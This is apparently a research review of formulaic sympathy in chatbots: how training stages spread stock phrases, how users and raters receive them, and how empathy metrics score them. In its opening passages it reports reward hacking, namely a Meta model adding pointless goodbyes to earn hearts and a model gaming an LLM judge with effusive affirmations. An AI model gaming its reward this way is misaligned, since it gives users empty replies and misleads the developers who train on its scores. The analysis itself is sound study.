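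Unlike in the counselling experiment, reply length doesn't confuse the result here. It changed by no more than 2%, so the extra goodbyes weren't a by-product of longer replies. The researchers call the behaviour reward hacking, and the term strictly applies in at least some conversations, because a goodbye in answer to a hello earns a higher score but helps nobody. However, the share of affected replies was small, and the gain in hearts was real. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

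The hearts came from the people in the conversations, not from hired raters. Meta's experience shows that a model can learn an empty phrase from the recipients' own reactions, because a reaction records that someone was pleased but not why. The trouble can therefore start without strangers judging replies meant for someone else, which complaints about stock sympathy often assume is the cause. Condolences could spread in the same way if grateful people tended to react to replies that happened to contain them.

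One published example hints at this. When a user said their day was going badly, the original model replied with sympathy and questions. A reply that the reward model scored higher kept the sympathy, added "tough times are temporary, and things can improve", and then offered support resources. The researchers picked the example to show a large difference in score, so it doesn't establish a trend, but the added sentence would fit in a reply to almost any distressed message.

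Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found a similar problem when they trained a small model to predict the next line in everyday conversations. An LLM judge compared each prediction with what the person had really said, and rewarded predictions that had a similar meaning and left nothing out. The scores rose throughout training, but the replies grew long and over-accommodating, with repeated affirmations and excessive politeness.

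Two people then compared 100 of the model's lines with the human ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's line 36.5% of the time before it was trained with the judge, and 0% of the time afterward. When a model learned directly from the human lines, with no judge, they preferred its line 47.25% of the time.

Affirmations were probably an easy way to match the target, because a long, agreeable reply covers more of what the real speaker might have said. The researchers tried filters and a reward for suitable length, but the model found other tricks. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but it was too expensive to use in training, so the researchers could only check this afterwards. They didn't count the affirmations, and the conversations weren't requests for support, so the result is less direct evidence about stock sympathy than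 Meta's. It does show that training with a judge can produce effusive replies even when nobody has told the judge to favour them.

### Other places the habit could start

Preference training multiplies the probabilities a model already gives to phrases, so a phrase may be common for reasons unrelated to ratings. Pretraining text is one possible source, since people write "I'm so sorry" to each other too. But base models, which are trained only on such text, produce much more varied replies than finished chatbots do, so pretraining alone doesn't explain why a model comes to rely on the phrase.

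Safety rules may explain some of the sameness, at least in emergencies. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gave five models 2,046 messages from people who might be in a mental health crisis, including messages about suicide, self-harm and panic. All five relied heavily on formulaic or default replies. Such replies aren't necessarily harmful, since two of the five models, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, rarely gave harmful replies.

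A developer has good reason to want consistent replies to people who mention suicide, and might train a model to follow a script regardless of how raters judge the wording. The researchers count the stock phrases as a weakness because replies containing them often fit poorly with what the person had said. Their audit covered only the replies, not the training, so it can't show whether scripts caused the phrases. Even if they did, someone dreading a eulogy isn't in that kind of danger, so scripts would explain stock phrases in ordinary support only if the habit spread beyond the cases it was meant for.

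Training on example replies is a more likely cause of the habit. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* compares base models with their finished versions on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The stories grew more varied with model size among base models but less varied among finished ones. The finished models may have had several kinds of training, so this comparison doesn't show that the examples caused the drop in variety. But when the researchers did their own fine-tuning on examples, using more of them reduced variety further, and the models that matched the examples best were the least varied.

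*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one cliché, a recurring story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Researchers could search the same kind of data for "you're not alone in this".

But training on examples doesn't have to make a model repetitive. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same question match when they come from a model and when they come from people. On social surveys, answers from three of the four models initially matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human answers did. After enough fine-tuning on the human answers, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, and fine-tuning made them less varied,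 moving them towards the human level.

This fits the finding that more examples can reduce variety, because a well-trained model matches the variety of its examples, whether wide or narrow. If 60% of the supportive replies in a fine-tuning set open with condolences, a model that learns them well will open about 60% of its own supportive replies that way. Skobelev and colleagues limit their good news to fine-tuning, and say that the causes tied to preference training, including typicality bias, persist however much preference data a developer collects.

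Studies that follow a model through the stages of training disagree about which stage reduces variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples left variety intact and the collapse came during preference training. Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage depends on the training data. In the Think line of Olmo 3 models, which learned from examples written by two other models, preference training removed 4% of the base model's variety of meaning, compared with 23% in the Instruct line, which had broader examples.

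Those percentages understate the effect of preference training, because it can only remove variety that remains after training on examples. It removed about a tenth of that remaining variety in the Think line and more than a third in the Instruct line. The two lines ended with similar shares of their original variety, 38% and 34%. Broader examples seem to have delayed much of the loss without preventing it.

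Optimising for a reward doesn't always narrow a model. When Olmo's developers skipped the examples and preference pairs and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it kept 93% of its variety. The rewards were for things like correct mathematics and working code, and the resulting models wrote stories no better than the base model's. The fully trained Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their variety in creative writing, yet an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Highly rated supportive replies can share a template in the same way that these better stories became more alike.

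Researchers could also test the claim about stock sympathy directly on Olmo 3, because its developers have published the model from after each training stage. They could give every version the same few thousand distressed messages and count the replies with stock phrases. Suppose the phrases appeared in 60% of replies after fine-tuning on examples and in 95% after preference training with β at 0.1. By the formula, a reward gap of about 0.25 would produce that rise, which corresponds to raters preferring replies with the phrases 56% of the time.

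If people comparing otherwise identical replies chose the one with the phrase about that often, their preference would be enough to explain the rise. If they had no preference, the phrase probably spread because it often appears alongside something else that scores well.

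## How recipients receive the phrases

If the phrases help the people who asked for support, they are not reward hacking, however they spread. Researchers and readers often confuse evidence about those recipients with evidence about very different readers.

How someone receives a phrase like "I'm so sorry you're going through this. You're not alone" can depend on their situation. A person struggling at midnight to write their father's eulogy may find it a relief. If they have talked to the same chatbot every night since he died, they may be reading it for the fifteenth time. Someone who only asked how long a eulogy should be may wonder why the chatbot is sorry. A rater paid to score the reply isn't preparing for a funeral, and can only judge whether it looks like a kind thing to say.

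Outside raters can misjudge how empathetic a reply felt to the person who received it. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked employees of a large technology company to bring their own problems and tasks to a chatbot and rate each reply's empathy from 1 to 5, unless empathy was irrelevant to that reply. Over about four weeks, 109 people completed 695 conversations. Each person used one of four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2.

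The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o, to predict the participants' average ratings for 672 of the conversations. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.37 with the real ratings. It chose the right level 49% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "very good". It was within one level 96% of the time, compared with 97% for always answering "good".

Human raters might have done better than GPT-4o, but they would have lacked some of the same information. For example, one participant marked replies down for not including videos but never told the chatbot that they wanted any.

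### Recipients who felt supported

Participants rated 90% of the 672 conversations as good or very good for empathy, although many of these were about work tasks rather than distress.

Participants praised some sentences that critics would call formulaic. One chatbot wrote, "I can definitely understand why you're feeling anxious about this situation". The participant found it "really helpful" that the reply acknowledged their feelings before moving on to practical steps, which is how the usual template begins. Another chatbot ended with "Keep going!" and a line about every step being a step in the right direction. Although this ending would suit almost anyone, the participant said it helped them leave the conversation on a positive note.

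Replies that left out validation could also get poor ratings. A participant who had described problems with their boss rated one reply "very poor" because it was "jumping to solutions right away".

Suh and colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned chatbots to people at random. People who used GPT-4 with instructions to be more empathic rated its empathy 0.35 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who used GPT-4 without them. The instructions also covered other behaviors, including curiosity, memory and attention to the person's circumstances. Recipients noticed and liked the combined changes, but the experiment doesn't show how much the caring phrases contributed.

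*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 270 adults who had already chosen to use ChatGPT for emotional support. They were recruited in April 2024 from 29 countries, with more than a third in South Africa. For emotional or mental health issues, 37% said ChatGPT was very helpful, 36% said helpful and 26% said a little helpful. One person said it was not helpful at all.

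Many of them said that ChatGPT made them feel validated. A 20-year-old man wrote that he opened up because it responded "more like a human who genuinely cared about the loss of my father". He also said he could tell that no human was behind the messages. Others valued the quick replies, the information, or being able to talk without burdening anyone.

These figures are not a success rate, because the researchers excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for support only once or twice. That makes sense in a study of regular users, but it would leave out someone who tried it, found its sympathy empty and gave up. The survey also asked about ChatGPT as a whole, so a person who disliked the condolences but got good advice could still call it very helpful.

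Recipients can enjoy a phrase that they recognise as a formula, so recognising it doesn't necessarily stop it from working. The title of a magazine feature by Caddy (2026), *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, gives an example of this reaction. Caddy found AI's constant praise annoying but met people who love it. The feature can show that such people exist but not how common they are, and it is about praise rather than sympathy.

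### What people mean by "hollow"

The words "superficial" and "generic" in Moylan and Doherty (2025), *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, come from eight mental health professionals, including trainee psychotherapists, assistant psychologists and crisis line volunteers. None was seeking help. In mid-2023 they played clients in conversations with Wysa, which its makers present as a mental health chatbot, and Replika, a companion app.

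One trainee psychotherapist said of the support, "it was so generic that I just existed in this space". A crisis line volunteer told Replika they felt suicidal and got a reply containing "you are important XOXO". Wysa sometimes repeated the person's own words. Therapists do this to show they are listening, but from Wysa it struck people as a lack of understanding.

Professionals who judge replies on behalf of imagined clients are closer to raters than to recipients. They know what good support looks like, so their criticism is useful, but they can't report whether a reply comforted them. The researchers also gave each of them a starting prompt based on their profession, and several of the resulting scenarios were severe, such as homelessness, domestic violence and child sexual abuse. A reply that fails badly in those scenarios might be adequate for someone nervous about a speech. Eight people's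 opinions of two apps in 2023 are also weak evidence about current models.

Some of the regular ChatGPT users surveyed by Luo and colleagues complained too, but often about a lack of warmth. A "very cold and distant" reply hurt one woman, and others objected when ChatGPT simply told them to see a doctor. Some complaints were closer to the usual criticism of stock phrases, including that replies were repetitive or too general to fit the person's situation.

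Suh and colleagues show how a caring sentence can fail because of what follows it. A participant who wrote about the guilt and heartbreak of suing their own sister was told, "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way". The chatbot then said it couldn't help and suggested talking to a mental health professional or someone they trusted. The participant accepted the recommendation but said "that's not how you lead". The chatbot gave the same reply to other distressing messages.

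The other participant was worried about making progress on several projects, and the chatbot gave them a list of seven suggestions. When they said this was overwhelming, the chatbot apologised and gave them another list, this time with three items. The participant called the empathy "superficial".

That apology referred to exactly what the person had just said, so it wasn't a stock phrase. It seemed superficial because the chatbot then did the thing it had apologised for. Making the apology more specific would not have helped much, but asking which project worried the person most might have. It's also unclear whether either reply would have been better without its apology, since a bare refusal, or a second list with no acknowledgement, might have been received even worse.

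In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) listed common complaints from the same participants' comments and used them to train models whose empathy suited the task. The complaints included overly formal or generic language and the repetition of similar responses and solutions, which can seem to lack genuine empathy. But users also complained that chatbots offered solutions before acknowledging their feelings, and that empathy tended to fade as a conversation went on.

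The list doesn't show how many people made each complaint, and it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same study. But it suggests that removing validation in response to complaints of hollowness would annoy some of the people who complained.

Many participants wanted acknowledgement that showed the chatbot had taken in what they said. One person, asking about their dog's odd behaviour, had mentioned cutting walks short. When the chatbot brought this up later, they wrote that "recalling that I took shorter walks made me feel heard". Another said they began the study thinking of empathy as lines like "wow that sounds really hard, I am so sorry". By the end, they wanted something subtler, with the chatbot asking questions, validating or giving advice at the right times.

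### When nobody asked for comfort

The participants marked empathy as irrelevant to 54% of the replies. About 44% of their conversations were for tasks such as writing or learning a skill. Before each conversation, they rated, from 1 to 3, how much empathy they wanted. They wanted about 0.7 points more for a personal issue than for an information task, even after the researchers accounted for differences between people. A model that adds sympathy to every reply will therefore often give it to people who find it irrelevant.

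OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, a March 2026 product announcement, that the previous ChatGPT model's tone could feel "cringe", and that the model could seem overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. The company said the new version would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

The announcement compares the two models' answers to someone who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI called this opening unnecessary and unhelpful.

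The main problem with "You're not broken" is that, even on first reading, it could introduce a worry the user didn't have. They hadn't said they felt broken, and they might have been miserable or just curious about the city's dating scene. The phrase could also become tiresome with repetition. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" assumes nothing doubtful when addressed to someone whose father has just died, but it could become tiresome by the fifteenth time.

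Stock phrasing and presumption need different fixes. A model that made up a new insecurity for every user would be specific and never repeat itself, but it would be even more presumptuous. To avoid presumption, the model has to judge whether the person wants comfort at all.

The newer model's sample answer also keeps most of the reassurance. It opens with the claim that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco and that "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them", and it includes the line "Not a personal failure" near the end. Talking about people in general is less presumptuous than telling the user that they aren't broken, but both answers open with reassurance when the user had asked for an explanation.

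OpenAI said the update responded to user feedback and that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". A test that scores replies one at a time can't measure how often a model says "you're not broken" to people who only wanted information.

The company did not publish how many people complained or whether any of them had come for emotional support. It gave percentages for the reduction in factual errors but none for tone. The announcement is good evidence that such phrases annoyed enough users for a developer to advertise their removal, but much weaker evidence about people in distress, who might have welcomed the same words.

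It also complicates the idea that learning from users always makes a chatbot effusive. Meta's chatbot learned to overuse "bye" from users' hearts, which can't show that a phrase irritated someone. A developer who also looks at complaints, which can show this, could reach a different conclusion from one who trains on hearts alone.

### The same words from a machine

People who say that a chatbot's sympathy feels hollow may be reacting to the words or to the fact that a chatbot wrote them. Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018) separated these two reactions in an experiment reported in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*.

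In a study on Koko, an app where people described something stressful and other users wrote back, 1,284 new users got a first reply written by another person. The app told about two-thirds of them that a person had written it and told the rest that a robot had. Of those told it was a person, 60.6% rated the reply "good", compared with 51.6% of those told it was a robot.

The recipients were real people who had written about their own troubles. The replies came from the same pool of human writers, so quality is unlikely to explain the difference of nine percentage points. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be between about 3 and 15 points.

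Some of the effect may come from how the robot introduced itself. Human replies arrived with the message "Someone replied to your post," while the robot said it was "just a robot" and still learning. The researchers hoped this modesty would make users more forgiving, but it might have led users to expect a bad reply. Koko's users were also young, averaging about 18 in a separate survey. In 2018 few people had ever had a good conversation with a chatbot, so the size of the effect could be quite different today.

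Morris and colleagues suggest that effort may matter as much as content. When a friend writes "I'm so sorry", the words show that someone took the time to think about the person's situation and reply, which the same words from a program don't show. One ChatGPT user in the study by Luo and colleagues similarly noticed the supportive words but still felt that ChatGPT "was not a real person" and couldn't understand her feelings.

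Differences between raters and recipients are hard to interpret because raters may not know who wrote a reply, while people who use ChatGPT always do. In the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, for example, the raters who preferred model-written replies to human ones didn't know which were which. If recipients rate the same phrases lower than raters do, the raters might be too easily impressed by formulas, or the recipients might be marking the replies down because a model wrote them. In the second case, better wording would remove only part of the difference.

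Comparing stock and specific replies, each labeled as written by a person or by a machine, would help show whether recipients object to the phrases themselves or to their source. If the phrases themselves are hollow, recipients should prefer specific replies under either label. If the problem is only the source, the machine label should lower the ratings of both kinds equally.

Labeling a reply as AI-written might also make readers discount some sentences more than others. "I'm so sorry" expresses a feeling that many readers will doubt a chatbot has. Readers may discount "You have to get through Friday without your brother" less, since it doesn't depend on the writer feeling anything. If so, being specific would help chatbots in a way it doesn't help people, and an experiment would miss this if raters weren't told who wrote each reply.

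### Replies written for someone else

Koko also in effect tested whether sympathetic replies can be reused. In 2016, Morris and colleagues built a program that searched old posts for one similar to a new user's. If it found a close match, it took a reply someone had written to the old post and presented it as the robot's own idea. Users rated 3,770 of these replies, 79% of them as "ok" or "good".

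One 17-year-old wrote that they were too anxious to go to the grocery store alone. The program sent them a reply written for another anxious person, which said several times that things would get better and ended, "It'll be okay. It will." Almost every sentence in that reply would count as a stock phrase, but the 17-year-old rated it "good".

Some of the worst mistakes came from details that fitted the original recipient but not the new one, such as a reply that treated a male user as female. A chatbot that knows little about a user can avoid this kind of mistake by using generic sentences.

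New replies from other users still got better ratings than recycled ones. The label may explain part of the difference, because users believed a robot had written the recycled replies. The program answered only when it found a close match, which the researchers expected for about one post in ten, and it avoided replies that earlier users had rated "bad". The result shows that people will often accept sympathy meant for someone else with a similar problem, but not that the same sentence would work for everyone or would work again on the same person.

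### After many replies

The most direct evidence on repetition comes from *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. The researchers took 69 emotional support conversations from the study by Suh and colleagues, measured tactic stickiness in each, and compared it with the user's answers to four questions about the experience:

| What the user rated | Correlation with stickiness (ρ) | p-value |
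|---|---|---|
| Success with the task | −0.155 | 0.204 |
| Engagement | −0.177 | 0.146 |
| Positive interaction | −0.172 | 0.157 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | −0.287 | 0.017 |

The symbol ρ stands for a correlation between rankings. It would be −1 if ranking the conversations from most to least sticky put them in order from lowest to highest rating, and about 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. All four correlations are negative, which is consistent with repetition putting people off. But a ρ of −0.287 is modest and accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings. With 69 conversations, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.49 to −0.05.

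The researchers also correlated the same four ratings with the number of new tactics each reply introduced, which makes eight tests. If there were no real relationships and the tests were independent, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. A common correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, which 0.017 does not meet. The p-value is also valid only if the conversations are independent, but each participant in the original study had at least five, so some of the 69 may well come from the same person.

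Even if the link is real, repetition may not be the cause. Someone whose problem isn't being solved may keep describing it, and so keep getting the same kind of reply. The unsolved problem would then explain both the sticky conversation and the person's reluctance to return. Replies that contain many tactics also score higher on stickiness by chance, so the crowding, rather than the repetition, might put users off.

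Stickiness also counts repeated advice as much as repeated sympathy. The correlation is a reason to investigate whether repeated sympathy drove people away, but it can't show that it did.

Suh and colleagues found that when participants had marked at least one reply in a conversation as poor, they rated the chatbot's overall empathy 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale. That is a large difference, nearly twice the benefit of the empathic instructions. Some of it could reflect mood, because the same person gave both ratings. But it suggests that one misplaced condolence, like the "really sorry" that introduced a refusal, could do more damage than several dull ones.

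These results concern repetition within a single conversation. People who return to a chatbot for weeks may tire of its phrases or come to find them reassuring. The four-week study was long enough for phrases to become familiar, but the researchers did not report how a participant's ratings changed from the first conversation to the last.

The ChatGPT survey can't show whether the phrases keep their effect when people read them repeatedly. About 27% of its participants used ChatGPT for support at least a couple of times a week, so they must have read its usual phrases many times. But Luo and colleagues did not compare these participants' ratings with those of less frequent users. Even if they had, high ratings from frequent users could reflect the fact that people who like the replies are more likely to keep using the chatbot.

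### Comparing replies with and without the phrase

None of these studies randomly varied whether recipients got a stock phrase in replies to their own messages. Morris and colleagues varied the label, and Suh and colleagues varied the chatbot and its instructions. Their results can't show whether the person writing the eulogy would feel less understood if the chatbot left out "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and kept the rest of its reply.

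Researchers could test how stock phrases affect people who already use a chatbot for support. For a month, each person would get replies that opened with a stock phrase, replies that opened with a sentence about their own situation, or replies that went straight to the advice. After some replies, they would say whether they felt understood, and at the end of each week they would say how well they were coping.

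Ratings of the first reply would show whether the phrase comforts people who have not yet grown used to it. If the stock version rated higher than the bare one at first but lower by the fourth week, the phrase would offer real comfort that fades with repetition. If it never rated higher, the phrase would offer these people no real comfort. The researchers could analyse practical questions separately to see whether sympathy irritates people who only want an answer.

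Researchers could also study the effect of the label without deceiving anyone. Volunteers would read and approve half of the chatbot's replies before they were sent, and the recipients of those replies would be told. If "I'm so sorry" meant more to recipients when a person had approved it, then part of the problem would be that the phrase comes from a chatbot.

A study like this would need to be much larger than most of those above. If 55% of people rated the bare reply "good" and 60% rated the stock one "good", researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to be likely to detect the difference from one rating each. Collecting several ratings from each person would reduce that number.

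## Measures that separate support from ritual phrasing

A measure that separates support from ritual phrasing should give a low score to a warm reply that would fit anyone and a high score to a plain reply that helps. Many published measures of empathy can't do this, because their designers built them to detect caring language whether or not it suits the person.

Suppose a user's father's funeral is on Friday, their brother isn't coming, and they can't get past the first line of the eulogy. The warm, stock reply is: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. What you're feeling is completely understandable, and there's no right way to cope. Be gentle with yourself, and remember you're not alone." A plain reply might be: "Skip the first line and write the ending first. Pick one thing your dad did every week and describe it. Two minutes is plenty, and someone else can read it on Friday if you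 can't."

The plain reply never mentions a feeling, and some people would find it brusque. But if it gets the eulogy written, a good measure should score it higher.

Few studies of support chatbots measure empathy directly. *Empathic Conversational Agent Platform Designs and Their Evaluation* (Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of mental health chatbots designed to be empathic. Only five evaluated empathy directly, all through people's own reports. In one study, users rated empathy while experts rated fluency, so it's unclear whether the two groups would have agreed. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues) found that researchers in that field often define empathy vaguely or not at all, which makes it hard to know what their scores mean.

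### Scales for caring behaviour

Communication researchers have graded comforting messages since the early 1980s. In the best-known scale, associated with Brant Burleson, trained coders rate each message for person-centredness, or how far it recognises someone's feelings and helps them make sense of those feelings. Messages at the bottom deny, criticise or ignore the feelings. Those in the middle offer sympathy or distraction without exploring the feelings, and those at the top explain why the feelings make sense in the situation.

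"I'm so sorry you're going through this" belongs in the middle of the scale, so a stock phrase can earn only limited credit. But the plain reply would score near the bottom because it ignores the person's feelings. A writer could also earn an undeserved high score by elaborating on feelings the person doesn't have, such as anger at the brother.

Trained coders apply the scale fairly consistently. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) cites an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.73 for 15-minute conversations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. It also cites studies in which most people who were asked to write comforting messages wrote ones of middling quality. A model that offers stock sympathy may therefore be about as person-centred as a typical human.

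Sharma and colleagues published a simpler scheme, EPITOME, in 2020. It covers replies to posts on mental health forums and has three parts, each scored 0 for absent, 1 for weak or 2 for strong:

- **Emotional reactions:** the reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern.
- **Interpretations:** the reply communicates an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences.
- **Explorations:** the reply tries to find out more about them.

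Keeping these scores separate helps identify stock sympathy, which should score high on emotional reactions and low on the other two. Adding them up would hide that pattern. The plain reply would score zero on all three.

A reply can more easily get an undeserved EPITOME score when a program does the coding. In *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) built a simple model that compares a reply with a small set of empathic examples, without using the message being answered. It did about as well as earlier systems on standard benchmarks, and it beat the best earlier system by 16.7 points at finding the words that make a reply empathic. If a program can do this well without the message, the benchmarks don't test whether a reply fits the message.

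Kumar and colleagues scored people comforting a chatbot on the six Lend-an-Ear dimensions, each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The three desirable dimensions are validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, and demonstrating understanding by paraphrasing. The three undesirable ones are giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing emotions.

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* combines the six dimensions into one score by reversing the ratings for the three undesirable ones, so that 1 becomes 5, and averaging all six. A reply that did none of the six things, perhaps just "Mm-hm", would get three 1s and three 5s. Its average of 3.0 would be higher than the 2.90 averaged by the study's human supporters.

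The instructions for the LLM judge in that study also favour stock phrases. They recommend "That sounds really tough" as validation. Their example of a good answer to someone who has just lost a job includes the sentence "I'm so sorry you're going through this."

The unsolicited advice dimension creates the opposite problem for the plain reply, which is nearly all advice. The person never asked "What should I do?", but saying that they are stuck on a task with a deadline comes close to asking. A judge who takes the rating question literally would mark the reply down for the advice that helped.

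A validating phrase can also come across as dismissive. Kumar and colleagues describe a supporter who wrote that "we all wish things were different". Experts called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everyone's, but one crowd worker called it validating. The ten-tactic scheme used to study templates gives a similar sentence, "Everyone has feelings like this", as an example of validation. "You're not alone" could be coded as validating or dismissive, depending on the scale and the coder.

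### Specificity, reflection and diversity

In *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024) tried measures that don't depend on how caring a reply sounds. They began with an imaginary chatbot that answers every happy message with "I'm happy to hear that" and every sad one with "I'm sorry to hear that". Raters who each saw only one exchange wouldn't notice the repetition.

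They then analysed nine real systems, all trained on the same 25,000 crowdsourced conversations. These systems are much older and weaker than current chatbots, so we can infer little about today's models from their scores, but researchers can still use the measures.

Their measure of specificity is the average rarity of a reply's words. For a word *w*, they calculate

IDF(w) = log(R / c_w)

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − lowest IDF) / (highest IDF − lowest IDF)

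where *R* is the number of samples in the dataset and *c_w* is the number that contain the word. The second formula rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 replies, and "I" appears in all of them, "sorry" in 500 and "eulogy" in one. "I" scores 0, "sorry" scores 0.10 and "eulogy" scores 1. A reply's specificity is the average for all its words. All nine systems scored lower than the human replies.

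Word rarity doesn't depend on the message, so a reply can score well without fitting it. A condolence about a goldfish would score well even if the person had lost their father. Poetic language would also score well. One model reply printed in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* compares losing a job to "a quiet storm you didn't expect to face". Those words are rarer than "sorry", but they would suit almost any misfortune. The probability formula that Li, Galley and colleagues used would avoid this mistake.

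Lee and colleagues measured reflection with PAIR, a program developed to give trainee counsellors feedback. It scores replies from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those that interpret what someone said than to those that only repeat it. All but one system scored below the human replies. The human scores were low too, so matching them would not show much skill. The researchers warn that PAIR may be less accurate here because its training data came from a different kind of conversation.

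Their diversity measure requires a whole set of replies. A program finds repeated word sequences and scores each one by multiplying its length in words by the number of times it appears. "I am so sorry" scores 12 if it appears once in each of three replies. The program replaces the highest-scoring sequence with a placeholder and searches again, until nothing repeats. It then arranges the shortened replies in a tree, where replies that start the same way share a branch.

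The people in the dataset gave 5,201 different replies to 5,255 prompts. One system, CEM, gave only 795 different replies, so it used each one between six and seven times on average. Another, KEMP, began all its replies with one of ten words, while people used 407 different first words.

A third system, EmoCause, gave 4,795 different replies and used more opening words than people did (759), but its replies were less specific than theirs. Measuring diversity therefore can't replace measuring specificity, since a chatbot that sent everyone a different irrelevant reply would score perfectly on diversity.

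Neither word rarity nor diversity shows whether a reply helps. The plain reply would score higher on rarity than the warm one because it contains words like "ending", "Friday" and "dad", but so would a wrong answer about the same eulogy.

### HEART and comparisons between replies

*HEART*, a benchmark from February 2026, combines judgements of warmth and specificity by having people and LLM judges choose between two replies. Its researchers took 280 points from existing support conversations where someone had revealed distress, conflict or a need for help. They added 20 in which they had rewritten the person's messages to be angry or resistant. Three people and each of the language models wrote the next reply. The LLM judges then chose the better reply in each pair and compared the two on five dimensions:

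| Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Human alignment | Sounds like a thoughtful person |
| Empathic responsiveness | Acknowledges and validates the feelings |
| Attunement | Follows the details, without generic reassurance |
| Resonance | Moves the conversation forward, for example with a next step |
| Task-following | Respects limits and addresses the person's goals |

Attunement is close to the measure that critics of stock phrases want, because generic reassurance lowers the score by definition. Under Resonance, the plain reply would earn credit for its advice. But the rubric's example of a highly responsive reply opens with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" before mentioning that the person is separated from their children. A judge could learn from this example that the opening matters, the detail matters, or both.

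The human raters, who never saw the rubric, chose the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons with a human reply, chose the human reply in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. GPT-5 ranked first overall with a rating of 1,612. The human entry, which used the best of the three human replies in each situation, was rated 1,510. That gap means people or judges would prefer GPT-5's reply to the human one about 64% of the time. Polaris 4.0, made by the company where the study's lead authors work, came second.

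GPT-5 scored 91.3 for attunement but only 62.9 for human alignment, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher for human alignment (52.3) than for attunement (34.4). So replies from a leading model aren't always generic, and a single empathy score would hide these differences. The scores depend on how good the judges are, though, and an LLM judge might credit a detail that a grieving person would find irrelevant.

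The models relied on a narrow set of strategies, mainly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the model families. But differences in the instructions could explain part of this result. The researchers told the models to acknowledge feelings, while the instructions for the human writers stressed a natural tone and guidance that respected boundaries.

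The angry and resistant messages are a useful addition because stock reassurance should fail on them. Human responders more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving they used elsewhere. This suggests a weakness in the models, but the benchmark has only 20 such cases, too few to measure it precisely.

### Scores from the people in the conversation

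All the measures so far depend on an outsider's reading of the text. SENSE-7, the set of conversations that Suh and colleagues collected, includes users' own ratings. Its seven dimensions define empathy by what users perceive in a chatbot's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside the model. Users also rated how much empathy they wanted, so researchers can check whether sympathy was welcome.

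Shayegani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between a conversation's average perceived empathy and the user's satisfaction with it. This suggests that the empathy ratings capture something users care about. It could also mean that users who got the help they wanted rated everything highly, including empathy.

User ratings are also hard to reuse. A rating applies to one reply in one conversation, so a developer with a new model needs new users or a program that predicts their ratings. Shayegani and colleagues trained new models with this data and reported closing 73% of the gap between desired and perceived empathy. They scored the new models with their own metrics and reward models, so users did not report the "perceived" empathy in that result.

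### The swap test and the deletion test

The swap test measures stock phrasing more directly by checking whether a reply would fit another person's message equally well. A researcher could mix the original message with nine others and ask a reader or a language model which one the reply answers. If the reply contains only stock phrases, the reader or model should pick the right message about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

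All ten messages should be about similar problems. If the other nine are about exams and breakups, the word "dad" is enough to identify the message being answered, and even a reply full of stock phrases will look specific. If three messages came from people stuck on a eulogy for their father, a reader could narrow the plain reply down to those three and would guess right about a third of the time. The reply would still be useful to all three people, so a reply doesn't have to be unique to help.

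Researchers should also swap each sentence separately, because one specific detail could let the whole reply pass the test. For example, "I'm so sorry about your dad's funeral. You're not alone, and your feelings are valid" contains one detail and two sentiments that would fit anyone.

Published studies have used tests closely related to the swap test. Lee and colleagues used one to check systems that measure empathy. They kept the replies the same but changed the messages before them so that the replies meant something different, and the systems still labelled the replies as empathic. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that can process speech, includes recordings of the same utterance in different contexts that change its meaning. A model that gave the same sympathetic reply in every context would be ignoring that difference. An older method, guessing the original message from a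 chatbot's reply, is nearly the same as the swap test.

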